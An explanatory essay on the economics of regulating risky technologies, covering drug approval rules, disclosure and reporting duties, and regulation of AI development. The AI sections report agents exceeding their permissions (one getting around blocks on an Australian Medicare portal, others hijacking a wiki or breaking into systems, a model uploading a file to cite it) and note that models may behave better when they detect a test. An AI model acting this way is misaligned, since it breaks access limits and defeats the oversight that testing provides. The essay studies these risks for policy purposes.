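The regulator could also cap the developer's profit from a drug, rather than only approving or refusing it. The cap would rise with the strength of the evidence, as long as the average cap for a useless drug was no more than the cost of the trial. For a $10 million trial, the cap could be as high as $1 billion if a useless drug would produce the same result only once in 100 trials. The FDA does not have the power to cap profits.

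A standard can also be too strict. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let companies choose the size of their trials, and count the good drugs that never enter a trial. They find a critical significance level at which a company with a drug only as good as existing treatments breaks even. Making the test any stricter keeps out no more bad drugs but discourages some good ones. Using rough public figures, they put this level between 10 and 20 percent for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion, compared with the usual 5 percent, which suits drugs that earn more.

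Both papers imply that regulators should ask for less evidence about less profitable drugs. This rule would be hard to explain to the patients who take those drugs. It also relies on companies knowing how good their drugs are before the trial. A company that only hopes its drug works may submit a useless one in good faith, and the profit condition does not prevent this.

### Paying for some of the tests

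When approval isn't very profitable, the regulator can pay part of the cost of testing instead of accepting weaker evidence. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a developer that runs several small trials and decides after each one whether to continue. The regulator refunds a fraction of the developer's costs if the developer wins approval.

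Looking at results early usually makes a lucky pass more likely, since the developer can stop testing when the results happen to look good. One protocol avoids this by turning each trial into a score that averages at most 1 if the product fails to meet the standard. The regulator multiplies the scores together and approves the product when the result reaches 20. A product below the standard then has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing, no matter when the developer stops.

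In one simulation, an antibiotic works for 65 percent of patients, where the standard is 50 percent. Sales are worth $240 million. Each trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and the company can run up to four trials of 200 patients. If approval is worth $2 billion to society, the best refund is 10.8 percent of the company's costs. This refund raises the benefit to society by about 5.5 percent and makes the company about 22 percent less likely to give up.

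Splitting up the trial matters much more than the refund. The whole scheme raises the benefit to society by 50 to 60 percent compared with a single trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35 percent if the single trial has the best refund of its own. But the simulated drug works, so these figures leave out any useless drugs that the scheme might attract. There should be few of these, at least from companies that know their drug doesn't work, because a 5 percent chance of $240 million is worth $12 million, much less than the cost of one trial.

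### Rejecting at a deadline

A developer that knows its product is bad may still apply, hoping for approval without good evidence. In *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence*, Honryo (2026) asks whether a deadline would discourage such applications.

In his model, a good product eventually produces proof that it is good, and a bad one never does. A regulator that cannot commit to an approval rule in advance sometimes approves without proof, because it believes most of the remaining applicants have good products. This gives companies with bad products just enough hope to stay for a while, so they drop out gradually. A deadline on its own makes things worse, because it ends the review before some of these companies have left.

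The result can change if the regulator also commits to reject every product that lacks proof. Companies that know their products are bad then never apply. Suppose approving a good product gives the regulator and the company a payoff of 1 each, and approving a bad one lowers the regulator's payoff by 1. Proof takes a year on average, and each year of review lowers the company's payoff by 0.2 and the regulator's by 0.1. The prior is 0.6, and a company with a promising product is 95 percent sure of it. Honryo's formulas give a best deadline of 4.3 years and an expected payoff of 0.52 for the regulator, compared with 0.50 without commitment.

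The gain is small and disappears when proof arrives slowly. If the company's yearly cost were 0.96 instead of 0.2, the company would apply only if it had some chance of approval on weaker evidence.

This commitment is also easy to keep at the deadline. After 4.3 years without proof, the regulator's belief that the product is promising has fallen to 0.2, so it would reject the product anyway. The regulator is more tempted to break the commitment early on, when the product still looks good and approval would save everyone the cost of waiting.

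Honryo's rule is stricter towards a struggling applicant, whereas McClellan's falling threshold is more lenient. The difference comes from what the developer knows. Leniency keeps an uncertain developer testing, but it also attracts developers who already know their products are bad.

### Learning after release

As in Gans's model, a regulator can accept weaker evidence if it can withdraw approval later. If withdrawal limited society's loss to 20 instead of 90, the break-even belief would fall from 0.9 to 20/30, or about 0.67.

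In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) study three decisions together: when to abandon testing, when to release the product, and when to withdraw it after bad news. The regulator can influence these decisions through approval rules, withdrawal and liability. In the 2022 version, they conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. They would shield firms from liability when a product brings large benefits to people other than the firm, since the fear of lawsuits could keep it off the market. When those benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages excessive experimentation.

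Withdrawing a product does harm once people rely on it. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) therefore ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen a decision, even though it will know more later.

Good regulation after release can also discourage a firm from looking for harm beforehand. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, discovering harm only exposes the firm to a fine. If the regulator bans such products but fines known harm as heavily as it can, the firm makes no profit whether or not it discovers the harm. To get the firm to investigate, the regulator has to ban some products whose harm is unknown and be more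 lenient with firms that reveal what they found.

### Testing AI models

An AI regulator often has to judge a model by its answers, without seeing how the provider built it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Bates and colleagues to this case. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The aim is for providers to expect a profit if and only if they meet the standard.

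They prove that this is possible only if random mixtures of failing models also fail and the set of failing results includes its boundary. Suppose a rule requires 75 percent accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 95 percent for the first group and 65 percent for the second, and another model does the reverse. Both fail, but a provider that sends each question to one of them at random scores 80 percent for both groups and passes without improving either model.

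It's debatable whether this is cheating, since both groups get 80 percent. To stop it, the regulator must either also turn away some providers that meet the standard honestly, or switch to a measure such as a weighted average of the two scores. In an experiment with image classifiers, Singh and colleagues tested a model that relied on misleading backgrounds and a better one trained to avoid this. The better model's licence rose to the maximum of 250, while the other never recovered its fee of 15.

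Any batch of answers can be used to measure accuracy, but a catastrophic failure may be extremely rare. Suppose a dangerous model fails catastrophically once in a million conversations and a safe one never does. The dangerous model then has a 99 percent chance of completing 10,000 test conversations without a catastrophic failure, so a clean result raises the probability that a model is safe from 0.6 to only about 0.602. In Bates and colleagues' terms, the false-positive rate is 99 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would take about 4.6 million test conversations.

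Automated testing could manage that number, which no drug trial could. But the calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real use and that testers would recognise the failure. A dangerous model may pass any number of test conversations if it fails only when a skilled attacker is involved, or if it behaves better when it detects a test. A trial release to a few users, such as Guerreiro and colleagues propose, is limited by the same problem.

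All the rules in this section need tests that separate good products from bad ones. When the tests hardly change anyone's belief, a lower threshold only leads to more uninformative tests, and a fast track rarely removes a developer that exaggerated. Honryo's deadline would reject safe and dangerous models alike, because no single result proves that a model is safe. Lenient approval followed by withdrawal cannot make up for weak tests if the first clear evidence of danger is the catastrophe itself, or if the company has published the model's weights.

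## What should each side disclose, and when?

A developer's tests inform the regulator, but the regulator also knows things the developer doesn't, such as what went wrong at other companies. Each side can therefore influence the other by choosing what to reveal, even when it can't give orders or pay. In a stopping problem, where a party decides when to stop, new information changes what that party believes, and expecting more information later gives it a reason to wait.

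Suppose a drug is already on sale and a better one will replace it in two years. Each year on sale is worth 1 to society if the drug is safe and −9 if it is dangerous, so the regulator will again leave it on the market only if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. The regulator currently puts that probability at 0.85 and, without more news, will permanently recall the drug today. The company makes the same profit every year whether or not the drug is safe, and it can run a test that would show for certain which it is.

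| What the company does | Expected years on sale | Society's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes a complete test now | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Promises a complete test in a year | 1.85 | 0.35 |
| Publishes a noisy test now | 1.89 | 0 |

Full and immediate disclosure is best for society but not for the company. A promise to disclose fully after a year works because the regulator expects to lose 0.5 in the first year but gain 0.85 in the second. A noisy test passes every safe drug and 63 percent of dangerous ones. A pass raises the regulator's belief that the drug is safe to 0.9, just enough to prevent a recall. If the company extended the delay to about 15 months, it would do as well as with the noisy test.

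This promise is hard to keep because, a year later, the company would rather run the noisy test than the complete one. A regulator that foresees this expects to gain nothing from the second year, so it recalls the drug today.

Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020), in *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, study this kind of recall decision when outside news about the product also arrives over time. A company that can commit to a disclosure plan does best by promising to reveal everything later. If it can't commit and its interests differ greatly from the regulator's, it releases a little information whenever the regulator is about to act, and the regulator gains nothing from it. If their interests are closer, the promise is believable even without commitment, because the company will eventually want to know the truth too. Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies hand trials to outside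 contractors partly because this makes the promise easier to believe.

Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, are more optimistic about promises. They find that a party that likes delay can do as well without binding itself as it could by doing so, though just telling the other side to wait may not be enough. Unlike Orlov and colleagues, who assume that behaviour depends only on the current situation, they let it depend on the past as well.

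The developer in the original worked example prefers a complete test before launch to a noisy one. From a prior of 0.6, a complete test gives it 6, since it launches only if the technology is safe. A noisy test that barely persuades the regulator gives it 4, because some of the launches are dangerous and cost it 30 each. The developer disagrees with society about how much uncertainty to accept, and a complete test removes the uncertainty. So even partial liability can make a developer want to know whether its technology is safe, provided that finding out costs little.

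### What the regulator should publish

When many firms can adopt a new technology, each may prefer to let the others try it first. In *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure*, Knoepfle and Salmi (2024) ask how a designer who wants the best overall result for these firms should publish the evidence from early adopters.

In their model, adoption is irreversible, and the technology is either good or bad for everyone. Each adoption may produce proof of which it is, so proof arrives faster when more firms adopt. Firms differ only in their patience. The designer commits to a disclosure policy in advance and can delay or withhold proof but cannot invent it.

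If the designer publishes everything at once, firms adopt gradually, at a speed that leaves the next firm indifferent between adopting and waiting. With the developer's payoffs from the worked example, this means

r × [10p − 30(1 − p)] = (1 − p) × b × 30,

where p is the belief that the technology is good and b is the rate at which a bad technology would currently be exposed. The left-hand side is the cost of waiting, and the right-hand side is the loss that waiting may avoid. With r at 10 percent a year and a belief of 0.8, b is only 1/30. At that pace, a bad technology would take 30 years on average to reveal itself. At a belief of 0.9 it would take five.

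Good news doesn't appear in the equation because it wouldn't change the decision of a firm that is about to adopt, while bad news would. Knoepfle and Salmi prove that the best policy is to publish bad news immediately and hold good news back until a single fixed date.

Holding back good news speeds up adoption because firms can no longer wait for it. It also makes silence more reassuring, since silence then means only that nobody has found a problem. Faster adoption exposes a bad technology sooner, which helps the more patient firms that adopt later, while the least patient firms do as well as they would under full publication.

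Hiding bad news would also speed up adoption, but Knoepfle and Salmi show that, however fast firms then adopted, the designer could never publish more bad news in total than it would by publishing it all at once.

The designer may have to set a late date for disclosing good news. Suppose the last firm to adopt without proof puts the probability that the technology is good at 0.85, and that, if it is good, there is an even chance that proof exists by the time this firm adopts. To stop the firm from waiting, the designer has to withhold any good news for another seven months. If the firm's belief is 0.8, the delay is almost seven years. During that time the designer may hold proof that the technology works while nobody adopts it, and the designer will be under great pressure to publish.

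The case for delaying good news also depends on adoption being too slow and on adopters bearing all the harm. If bystanders bear much of it, adoption may already be too fast. The case for publishing bad news at once still holds, and it matches practice in clinical trials, where researchers often report benefits at the end but must report serious side effects promptly.

### Encouraging, then discouraging

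A principal may want an agent to continue up to a certain date and then stop. *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026) studies this case when only the principal knows how much a success would be worth to the agent. The principal might be a health service that knows what it would pay for a new drug.

Suppose a project has a 0.6 chance of being good, and a good project succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. A success is worth four times as much to the principal as giving up and doing something safe, and either two or eight times as much to the researcher. With a discount rate of 10 percent, Chen and Liu's formulas imply that the principal wants the work to stop after 6.1 years without a success. A researcher who knew its value to them was low would stop after 3.6 years, and one who knew it was high would stop after 7.9.

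The principal provably needs at most two disclosures. At one date before 6.1 years, it tells some researchers that the value is low. Those who hear nothing become more confident and continue. At one date after 6.1 years, it tells some researchers that the value is high, and those who hear nothing become less confident and stop.

The case for disclosing on a single date depends on how the two sides view risk. A researcher with a low-value project in effect faces a lottery over stopping dates, and spreading the principal's disclosures over many dates makes that lottery riskier. Chen and Liu compare the two sides' Arrow–Pratt coefficients of risk aversion, −u″/u′, where u is a party's payoff as a function of the stopping date. The coefficient measures how much a party cares about the spread of the date relative to its average. If the principal's coefficient is higher, it prefers a single date,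 even though stopping is then earlier on average. If the researcher's is higher, the principal does better to spread out its disclosures and get a later average stopping date.

When both sides discount the future equally, the principal's coefficient is higher before its preferred date, so one disclosure is enough. If the researcher is very impatient, this can reverse for a while, and the bad news then comes out gradually.

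For a regulator facing an overeager developer, the second disclosure is the relevant one, but it can have very little effect. Suppose the researcher is 80 percent sure that the value is high and would otherwise work for 7.5 years. Under the best disclosure policy, a little under half of such researchers learn that the value is high and work for 7.9 years, while the rest stop after 7.1 years. The principal gains almost nothing from this, and should instead impose a deadline of 6.1 years if it can.

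A regulator that wants more testing can also choose when to reveal how much it will require. Suppose approval is worth 10 to a developer, a year of testing costs 1, and only the regulator knows whether the product needs six years of tests or twelve. A developer that knew it needed twelve would never start. If it finds out after two years of testing, the remaining ten years will cost 10, so approval is just worth the cost of finishing. A developer that doesn't know the requirement will start if the chance of needing only six years is at least one third.

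Ely and Szydlowski (2020), in *Moving the Goalposts*, show that a policy like this is best for a principal that knows how hard the task is. If the agent is too pessimistic to start, the principal first has to disclose enough to make it more hopeful. The developer knows about the policy and accepts the odds, but a developer that turns out to need twelve years ends up 2 worse off than if it had never begun. Zhao, Mezzetti and colleagues (2021), in *Contracting over Persistent Information*, study an agent that chooses repeatedly between tasks instead of deciding once when to quit. They find that the principal may have to reveal information many times, and that more patient agents learn the truth later.

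### Announcing the rules early

Developers also wait to find out what a regulator will do. *Providing Certainty* (Choi, Schlom and Zhu, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to a regulator who wants a company to build a testing laboratory now. The laboratory costs 6 and earns 1 in each of two periods. The regulator will add a subsidy in the second period, and each unit of subsidy will cost the regulator either 1 or 2, with equal probability.

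The regulator's cheapest plan is to pay 8 if subsidies turn out to be cheap and nothing if they are expensive. The average payment is 4, which just covers the company's loss. But if late investors can claim the subsidy too, the company will wait and build only if the subsidy is 8, for an expected profit of 1.5. To prevent this, the regulator has to promise 5 in the cheap case and 3 in the expensive one. The average payment is still 4, but the regulator's expected cost rises from 4 to 5.5, and the company is no better off.

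The regulator doesn't always have to announce its policy at the start. Choi and colleagues find that when evidence arrives slowly and the company is impatient, the regulator can wait until it wants the investment and then announce a simple rule. The same logic suggests that a regulator that wants developers to hold off should instead let the terms of approval depend on future evidence.

### What the developer will volunteer

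A developer that needs continued funding or permission will choose its reports with that in mind. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) models a startup that wants an investor to keep paying for as long as possible. Only the startup can see progress on the two-stage project, and it proposes the terms for reporting.

Suppose each stage takes two years on average, and the finished project is worth 10 to the investor if completed within four years. If funding costs 1.9 a year, the startup only has to promise to report when the whole project is complete, and it can even delay that report a little. If funding costs 2.1 a year, the startup also has to promise to admit at some date if it hasn't finished the first stage. An investor that could see everything would stop at 1.4 years if the first stage wasn't complete. The startup sets the date at about 3.3 years, the latest the investor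 will accept.

Senkov's model is about progress, not safety, but its lesson applies to safety too. A developer that drafts its own reporting plan will plan to report success first and set the date for admitting failure as late as it can. A regulator that can set the milestones and dates itself should do so.

Developers are even less likely to volunteer news of accidents, at least when a report leads to a halt. Take the earlier case in which one accident divides the odds that the technology is safe by six. If a developer puts the probability of safety at 0.95, an accident lowers it to 0.76. The developer would still gain 0.4 from a launch, but society would lose 14. The regulator would forbid the launch if it heard about the accident, so the developer doesn't report it.

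A developer at 0.9 falls to 0.6 after an accident and no longer wants to launch, so it has less reason to hide what happened. The accidents it most wants to hide are the ones that leave it between 0.75 and 0.9, the range in which it disagrees with society. (Inside a company the temptation can be to hide good news, as with the scientist who wants to keep a large bonus.)

Concealment also hurts honest developers. If a regulator expects half of all accidents to go unreported, a developer that really had no accidents has to wait twice as long to persuade it.

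### When a duty to report discourages looking

A developer can't report a flaw it hasn't found, even if reporting is compulsory and concealment is punished. Suppose one product in five has a hidden flaw. A search costs the developer 1 and finds any flaw, which then costs 5 to repair. If nobody looks, a flaw causes an accident half the time, and the accident costs the developer 30 and society 90.

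If the developer has no duty to report flaws, it searches for them. An undetected flaw costs it 15 on average and a repair costs 5, so its expected gain from searching is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Now suppose it must report any flaw it finds, and a report leads to a temporary halt.

| Cost of the halt to the developer | Expected penalty for hiding a flaw | What the developer does | Gain from searching |
|---|---|---|---|
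| 8 | 4 | Searches, repairs and hides | 0.2 |
| 8 | 10 | Doesn't search | −0.6 |
| 3 | 4 | Searches, repairs and reports | 0.4 |

Raising the penalty for concealment makes things worse here, because the regulator still gets no reports and now nobody repairs the flaws. Reducing the cost of the halt leads the developer to search for flaws and report them. In this example, a duty to report discourages searching whenever finding a flaw costs the developer more than 5 on top of the repair.

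Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) makes the general argument that companies learn more about their products when they may keep bad results to themselves, although what they learn is put to better use when disclosure is compulsory. Orlov and colleagues find something similar for a company with no duty to search. Because the company has to disclose whatever it learns, it begins with noisy tests that are unlikely to reveal a problem.

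Regulators can respond by requiring developers to search for flaws, for example by specifying the tests or monitoring they must carry out. This works as long as regulators know what a proper search looks like. Otherwise, they have to make developers better off finding a flaw than missing one.

Leniency can encourage violators to report themselves. In Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), a violator with a 0.4 probability of paying a fine of 20 has an expected fine of 8, so it will report itself if the fine for doing so is slightly lower. The law still deters violations about as well as before because the expected fine is almost the same, and the authorities spend less on investigations.

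The regulator may have to reduce the fine further to encourage the developer to search for flaws as well. A lower fine also gives the developer less reason to avoid flaws in the first place, unless it would still lose a lot from an accident. Leniency is therefore safest for near misses and for flaws the developer finds before they do harm.

American aviation has a scheme of this kind. Pilots who report their mistakes to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The scheme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The Environmental Protection Agency similarly waives a large part of its penalties for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it. It can still collect any money a company saved by breaking the rules.

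### Reporting duties for AI

Drug trials have long had strict reporting deadlines. In the United States, a company running a trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, and within seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a similar deadline for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

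- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- death or injury from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to evade control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

New York has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline, due to take effect in January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

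Most of what AI companies disclose about misbehaving models falls outside these duties. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of such behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for future reports. In one case, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, according to Fortune.

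Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times as six business days for simple cases and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable, so outsiders may wait longest for the news they most need. The company has reason to be cautious about publishing a security hole before it is fixed, but not to delay telling the victim privately.

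OpenAI chooses which cases to report, so outsiders can't use their number to judge how safe its models are. The company warns that the reports don't show how often misbehaviour occurs. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. The company said the hijacking wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

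The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine during an internal test when it got around the blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and reached files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, during a review of its models' behaviour, and told the agency that runs the portal on September 10.

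OpenAI didn't know for the first 54 of the 84 days, then took another 30 to tell the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". It then emailed a public mailbox, which staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency took another five days to alert Australia's cybersecurity centre.

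A 15-day limit would have halved the 30 days, but California's 15-day limit probably wouldn't have applied even if the breach had happened there, because nobody was hurt and the agent doesn't appear to have deceived OpenAI. Ordinary data-breach laws require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, but in this case the organisation hadn't noticed the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the organisation missed it.

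No reporting deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI discovered the breach, since such deadlines run from discovery. Only closer monitoring by OpenAI or the agency could have done that. OpenAI found the breach because it went looking, and it then faced a public rebuke from the prime minister and an inquiry into possible crimes. If governments want companies to keep looking, they should base the penalty on the 30 days of silence after discovery and be more lenient about the breach itself.

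## When does private learning make society worse off?

A company that looks for dangers usually makes better decisions, but better information can leave the public worse off if only the company sees the results and it also decides whether to launch.

Return to the developer in the worked example, which starts with a belief of 0.6 that its technology is safe. Suppose it can run one free test in private. If the technology is dangerous, the test reveals this with probability q. If the technology is safe, the test finds nothing. After a silent test, the developer's belief is

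p = 0.6 / [0.6 + 0.4(1 − q)].

The developer launches if p is at least 0.75, which requires q to be at least 0.5. Society then gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 90 with probability 0.4(1 − q), the chance that the technology is dangerous and the test misses it. Society's expected payoff is therefore 6 − 36(1 − q).

| Chance q that the test reveals a danger | Belief after silence | Does the developer launch after silence? | Developer's expected payoff | Society's expected payoff |
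|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes | 0 | −12 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | Yes | 2.4 | −4.8 |
| 5/6 | 0.90 | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | Yes | 6 | 6 |

Without a test, the technology is not launched. A test that catches half of all dangers is enough to get it launched, and society expects to lose 12. Launching after the test finds no danger benefits society only if q, the share of dangers the test catches, is above five sixths.

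Free information can't hurt someone who decides only for themselves, because they can ignore it. The developer's expected payoff therefore never falls below zero. Society can still end up worse off, because the developer decides how to use the information.

No test could make society worse off by more than 12. The developer bears a third of the harm and launches only if it expects at least to break even, so the expected harm to society is at most three times the expected gain. Society's expected net loss is therefore at most twice the expected gain, which is itself at most 6. The loss reaches 12 only when the developer launches every safe technology and expects exactly to break even.

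The launch levy of 6 fixes this case by raising the developer's threshold to 0.9. The developer then launches only if q is at least five sixths, and society no longer loses. But the regulator calculated the levy assuming that the developer bears 30 of the harm. If the developer bears only 10, its expected payoff is 10p − 10(1 − p) − 6, or 20p − 16, and its threshold is 0.8.

The correct levy would have been 8, but the regulator may not notice the mistake because this developer still won't launch at a belief of 0.6. If q is 0.625, however, a silent test raises the developer's belief to 0.8. The developer then launches, and society's expected loss is 7.5.

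### The worst way to learn

Developers usually learn more than once. Suppose a technology has several stages, and each one adds 10 to both parties' payoffs if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, each stage does three times as much additional harm as the previous stage, and the developer again bears a third of the harm.

| Stage | Society's additional loss if dangerous | Belief society needs | Belief the developer needs | Belief the developer needs with a levy of 6 per stage |
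|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 270 | 0.964 | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| 3 | 810 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.986 |

Suppose the developer again starts with a belief of 0.6 and pays no levy, but now gets some evidence before each stage. If no warning appears, its belief rises to 0.75, then 0.9, then 0.964, each time just enough for it to proceed. Half of all dangerous technologies reach the first stage, one in six reaches the second, and one in 18 reaches the third. From each stage to the next, the harm triples and the chance of it falls to a third, so society expects to lose 12 at every stage. The developer reads the evidence correctly and grows more confident throughout, yet society's expected loss reaches 36 over three stages and 120 over ten.

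In the November 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this pattern is the worst case among all the ways the developer might learn, under any tax that leaves the developer less risk-averse than society. They assume that the regulator knows the developer's preferences but learns nothing itself, which they regard as an approximation to the short run.

Under any such tax, the worst case is a bad-news process that creates *weak optimism*, a growing confidence that is enough to make the developer continue but would not persuade the regulator. To define it, let m(l) be the lowest belief at which the developer would take the technology as far as level l if it expected to learn nothing more. Let l₀ be the level it would choose at its prior p₀. As long as there is no bad news, its belief at level l is

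p(l) = p₀ if l is below l₀, and p(l) = m(l) from l₀ onwards.

By Bayes' rule, the chance that bad news has arrived by level l is 1 − p₀/p(l). In the staged example, the chance of bad news before the first stage is 1 − 0.6/0.75 = 0.2, half the 0.4 chance that the technology is dangerous.

Bad news in this process proves that the technology is dangerous, so the developer stops when it arrives. A safe technology never produces bad news, so the developer always develops it fully. The developer continues with a dangerous technology until bad news arrives, which is too far and too often from society's point of view.

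In the proof, an opponent chooses what the developer learns in order to hurt society. If the developer would stop while still unsure, the opponent could instead supply further evidence that makes it just willing to continue until it gets definite bad news. The developer is indifferent to this change, but society, which is more risk-averse, gains nothing and may lose. The opponent therefore only has to choose when the bad news arrives, and society does worst when it arrives as late as possible without making the developer quit first.

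An earlier version of the paper also covers some taxes outside this class. For these taxes, the worst case is still a bad-news process, but it doesn't necessarily keep the developer exactly indifferent throughout.

At each level, a developer in this situation would be just as willing to continue if it expected no more evidence. A cautious company that refuses to count on future discoveries would therefore follow the same path.

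### Why a tax that is right today fails later

The staged example also shows what can go wrong with a linear tax, which charges the same amount for each stage, although the tax works when the prior is 0.95. At that prior, society wants the first stage but not the second, while an untaxed developer wants both. With a tax of 6 per stage, the developer needs a belief of 0.96 to continue to the second stage, so it stops after the first. This is exactly what society wants, and its expected gain is 5.

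Now suppose the developer can learn. If silence raises its belief to 0.96, it continues to the second stage, although society would need a belief of 0.964. Although the gap is small, the second stage lowers society's payoff by 1.2 on average. The third stage lowers it by 1.7, and later stages by up to 1.9 each. After five stages, society's expected payoff has fallen from 5 to −1.5.

The levy fails because it equals the harm to others only for the first stage, at a belief of 0.9. The correct levy is 6.43 for the second stage and 6.59 for the third. A regulator could charge a different amount at each stage, but it would have to know the stakes of each stage before anyone had reached it.

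In the 2024 version, Koh and Sanguanmoo find the same sequence for linear taxes in general. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing until it reaches the level the tax was designed for, and weak optimism then leads it past that level. The tax may still be much better than no tax. In the staged example, society could lose 19 at each stage from the third onwards without the levy.

### How a small difference becomes a large loss

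The two parties may also disagree because they feel differently about risk, even if the developer bears its full share of the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo give an example in which each level of technology multiplies everyone's consumption by about 2.7 if the technology is safe and divides it by 2.7 if it is dangerous. A party's utility from consumption c is

c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where γ is its coefficient of relative risk aversion. A higher γ gives more weight to losses. If consumption grows at rate a in the safe case and shrinks at rate b in the dangerous one, society's worst-case loss has no limit when

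(γ_P − 1) / (γ_A − 1) > 1 + a/b.

Here P is the regulator and A is the developer. In the example, the rates are equal, so the right-hand side is 2. The regulator's coefficient is also 2. If the developer's coefficient is 1.6, the left-hand side is 1.67 and the loss is bounded. Society's worst expected payoff settles at about −3, compared with −1 if nobody developed the technology. If the developer's coefficient is 1.4, the left-hand side is 2.5 and society's worst expected payoff falls without limit as the technology advances.

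The figure of −3 corresponds to a prior of 0.5. From that prior, a dangerous technology reaches level l with probability e^(−2(γ_A − 1)l), and society's utility there is −e^l. At level 10, that utility is about −22,000. The probability of reaching level 10 is about six in a million if the developer's coefficient is 1.6 and three in 10,000 if it is 1.4. Multiplying utility by probability gives about −0.14 for a coefficient of 1.6 and −7 for 1.4. At higher levels, the product shrinks towards zero for 1.6 but becomes more negative for 1.4.

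A linear tax doesn't change the condition, as long as it leaves the developer less risk-averse than society. But the loss is infinite only if harm can grow without limit. If the technology has a highest level, or the harm has a ceiling, the loss is finite, though it may still be enormous.

The second part of the theorem lets the developer's preferences be unknown as well. Any tax without a hard limit then has an unlimited worst case, provided that the possible harm outgrows the possible gain. The proof uses a developer so keen that it would take the technology almost to the end on its prior beliefs alone, so this part of the theorem is about reckless developers rather than private learning.

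### Does AI development look like this?

Koh and Sanguanmoo think weak optimism arises naturally when harm is rare and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, a financial crash or an AI catastrophe. They quote Michael Cohen and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2024 that safety tests of sufficiently capable AI agents are likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. They also point to AI scientists who warn about the technology and keep building it. Weak optimism could explain this, but so could fear that a rival will build it first, or good private evidence that they can manage the risk.

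Developers argue that gradual release teaches them how to make AI safer. Altman wrote in January 2025 that it also gives society time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument. The company once expected a sudden jump to human-level AI, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can apply lessons from each system to the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into several organisations' systems, Altman called the incidents learning experiences. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

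The worked example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a limited release does only 1 percent of the full harm if the technology is dangerous, and reveals the danger with probability q. From a prior of 0.6, the limited release followed by a full launch after silence is worth

6 − 36(1 − q) − 0.36

to society, ignoring the small gain from the limited release itself. This is positive only if q is above about 0.84. If a limited release catches fewer dangers than that, but enough to satisfy the developer, society would be better off if it had never started.

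Lessons from one system also have to apply to the next. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a danger appears only above some level of ability, a good safety record with models below that level is no evidence about it.

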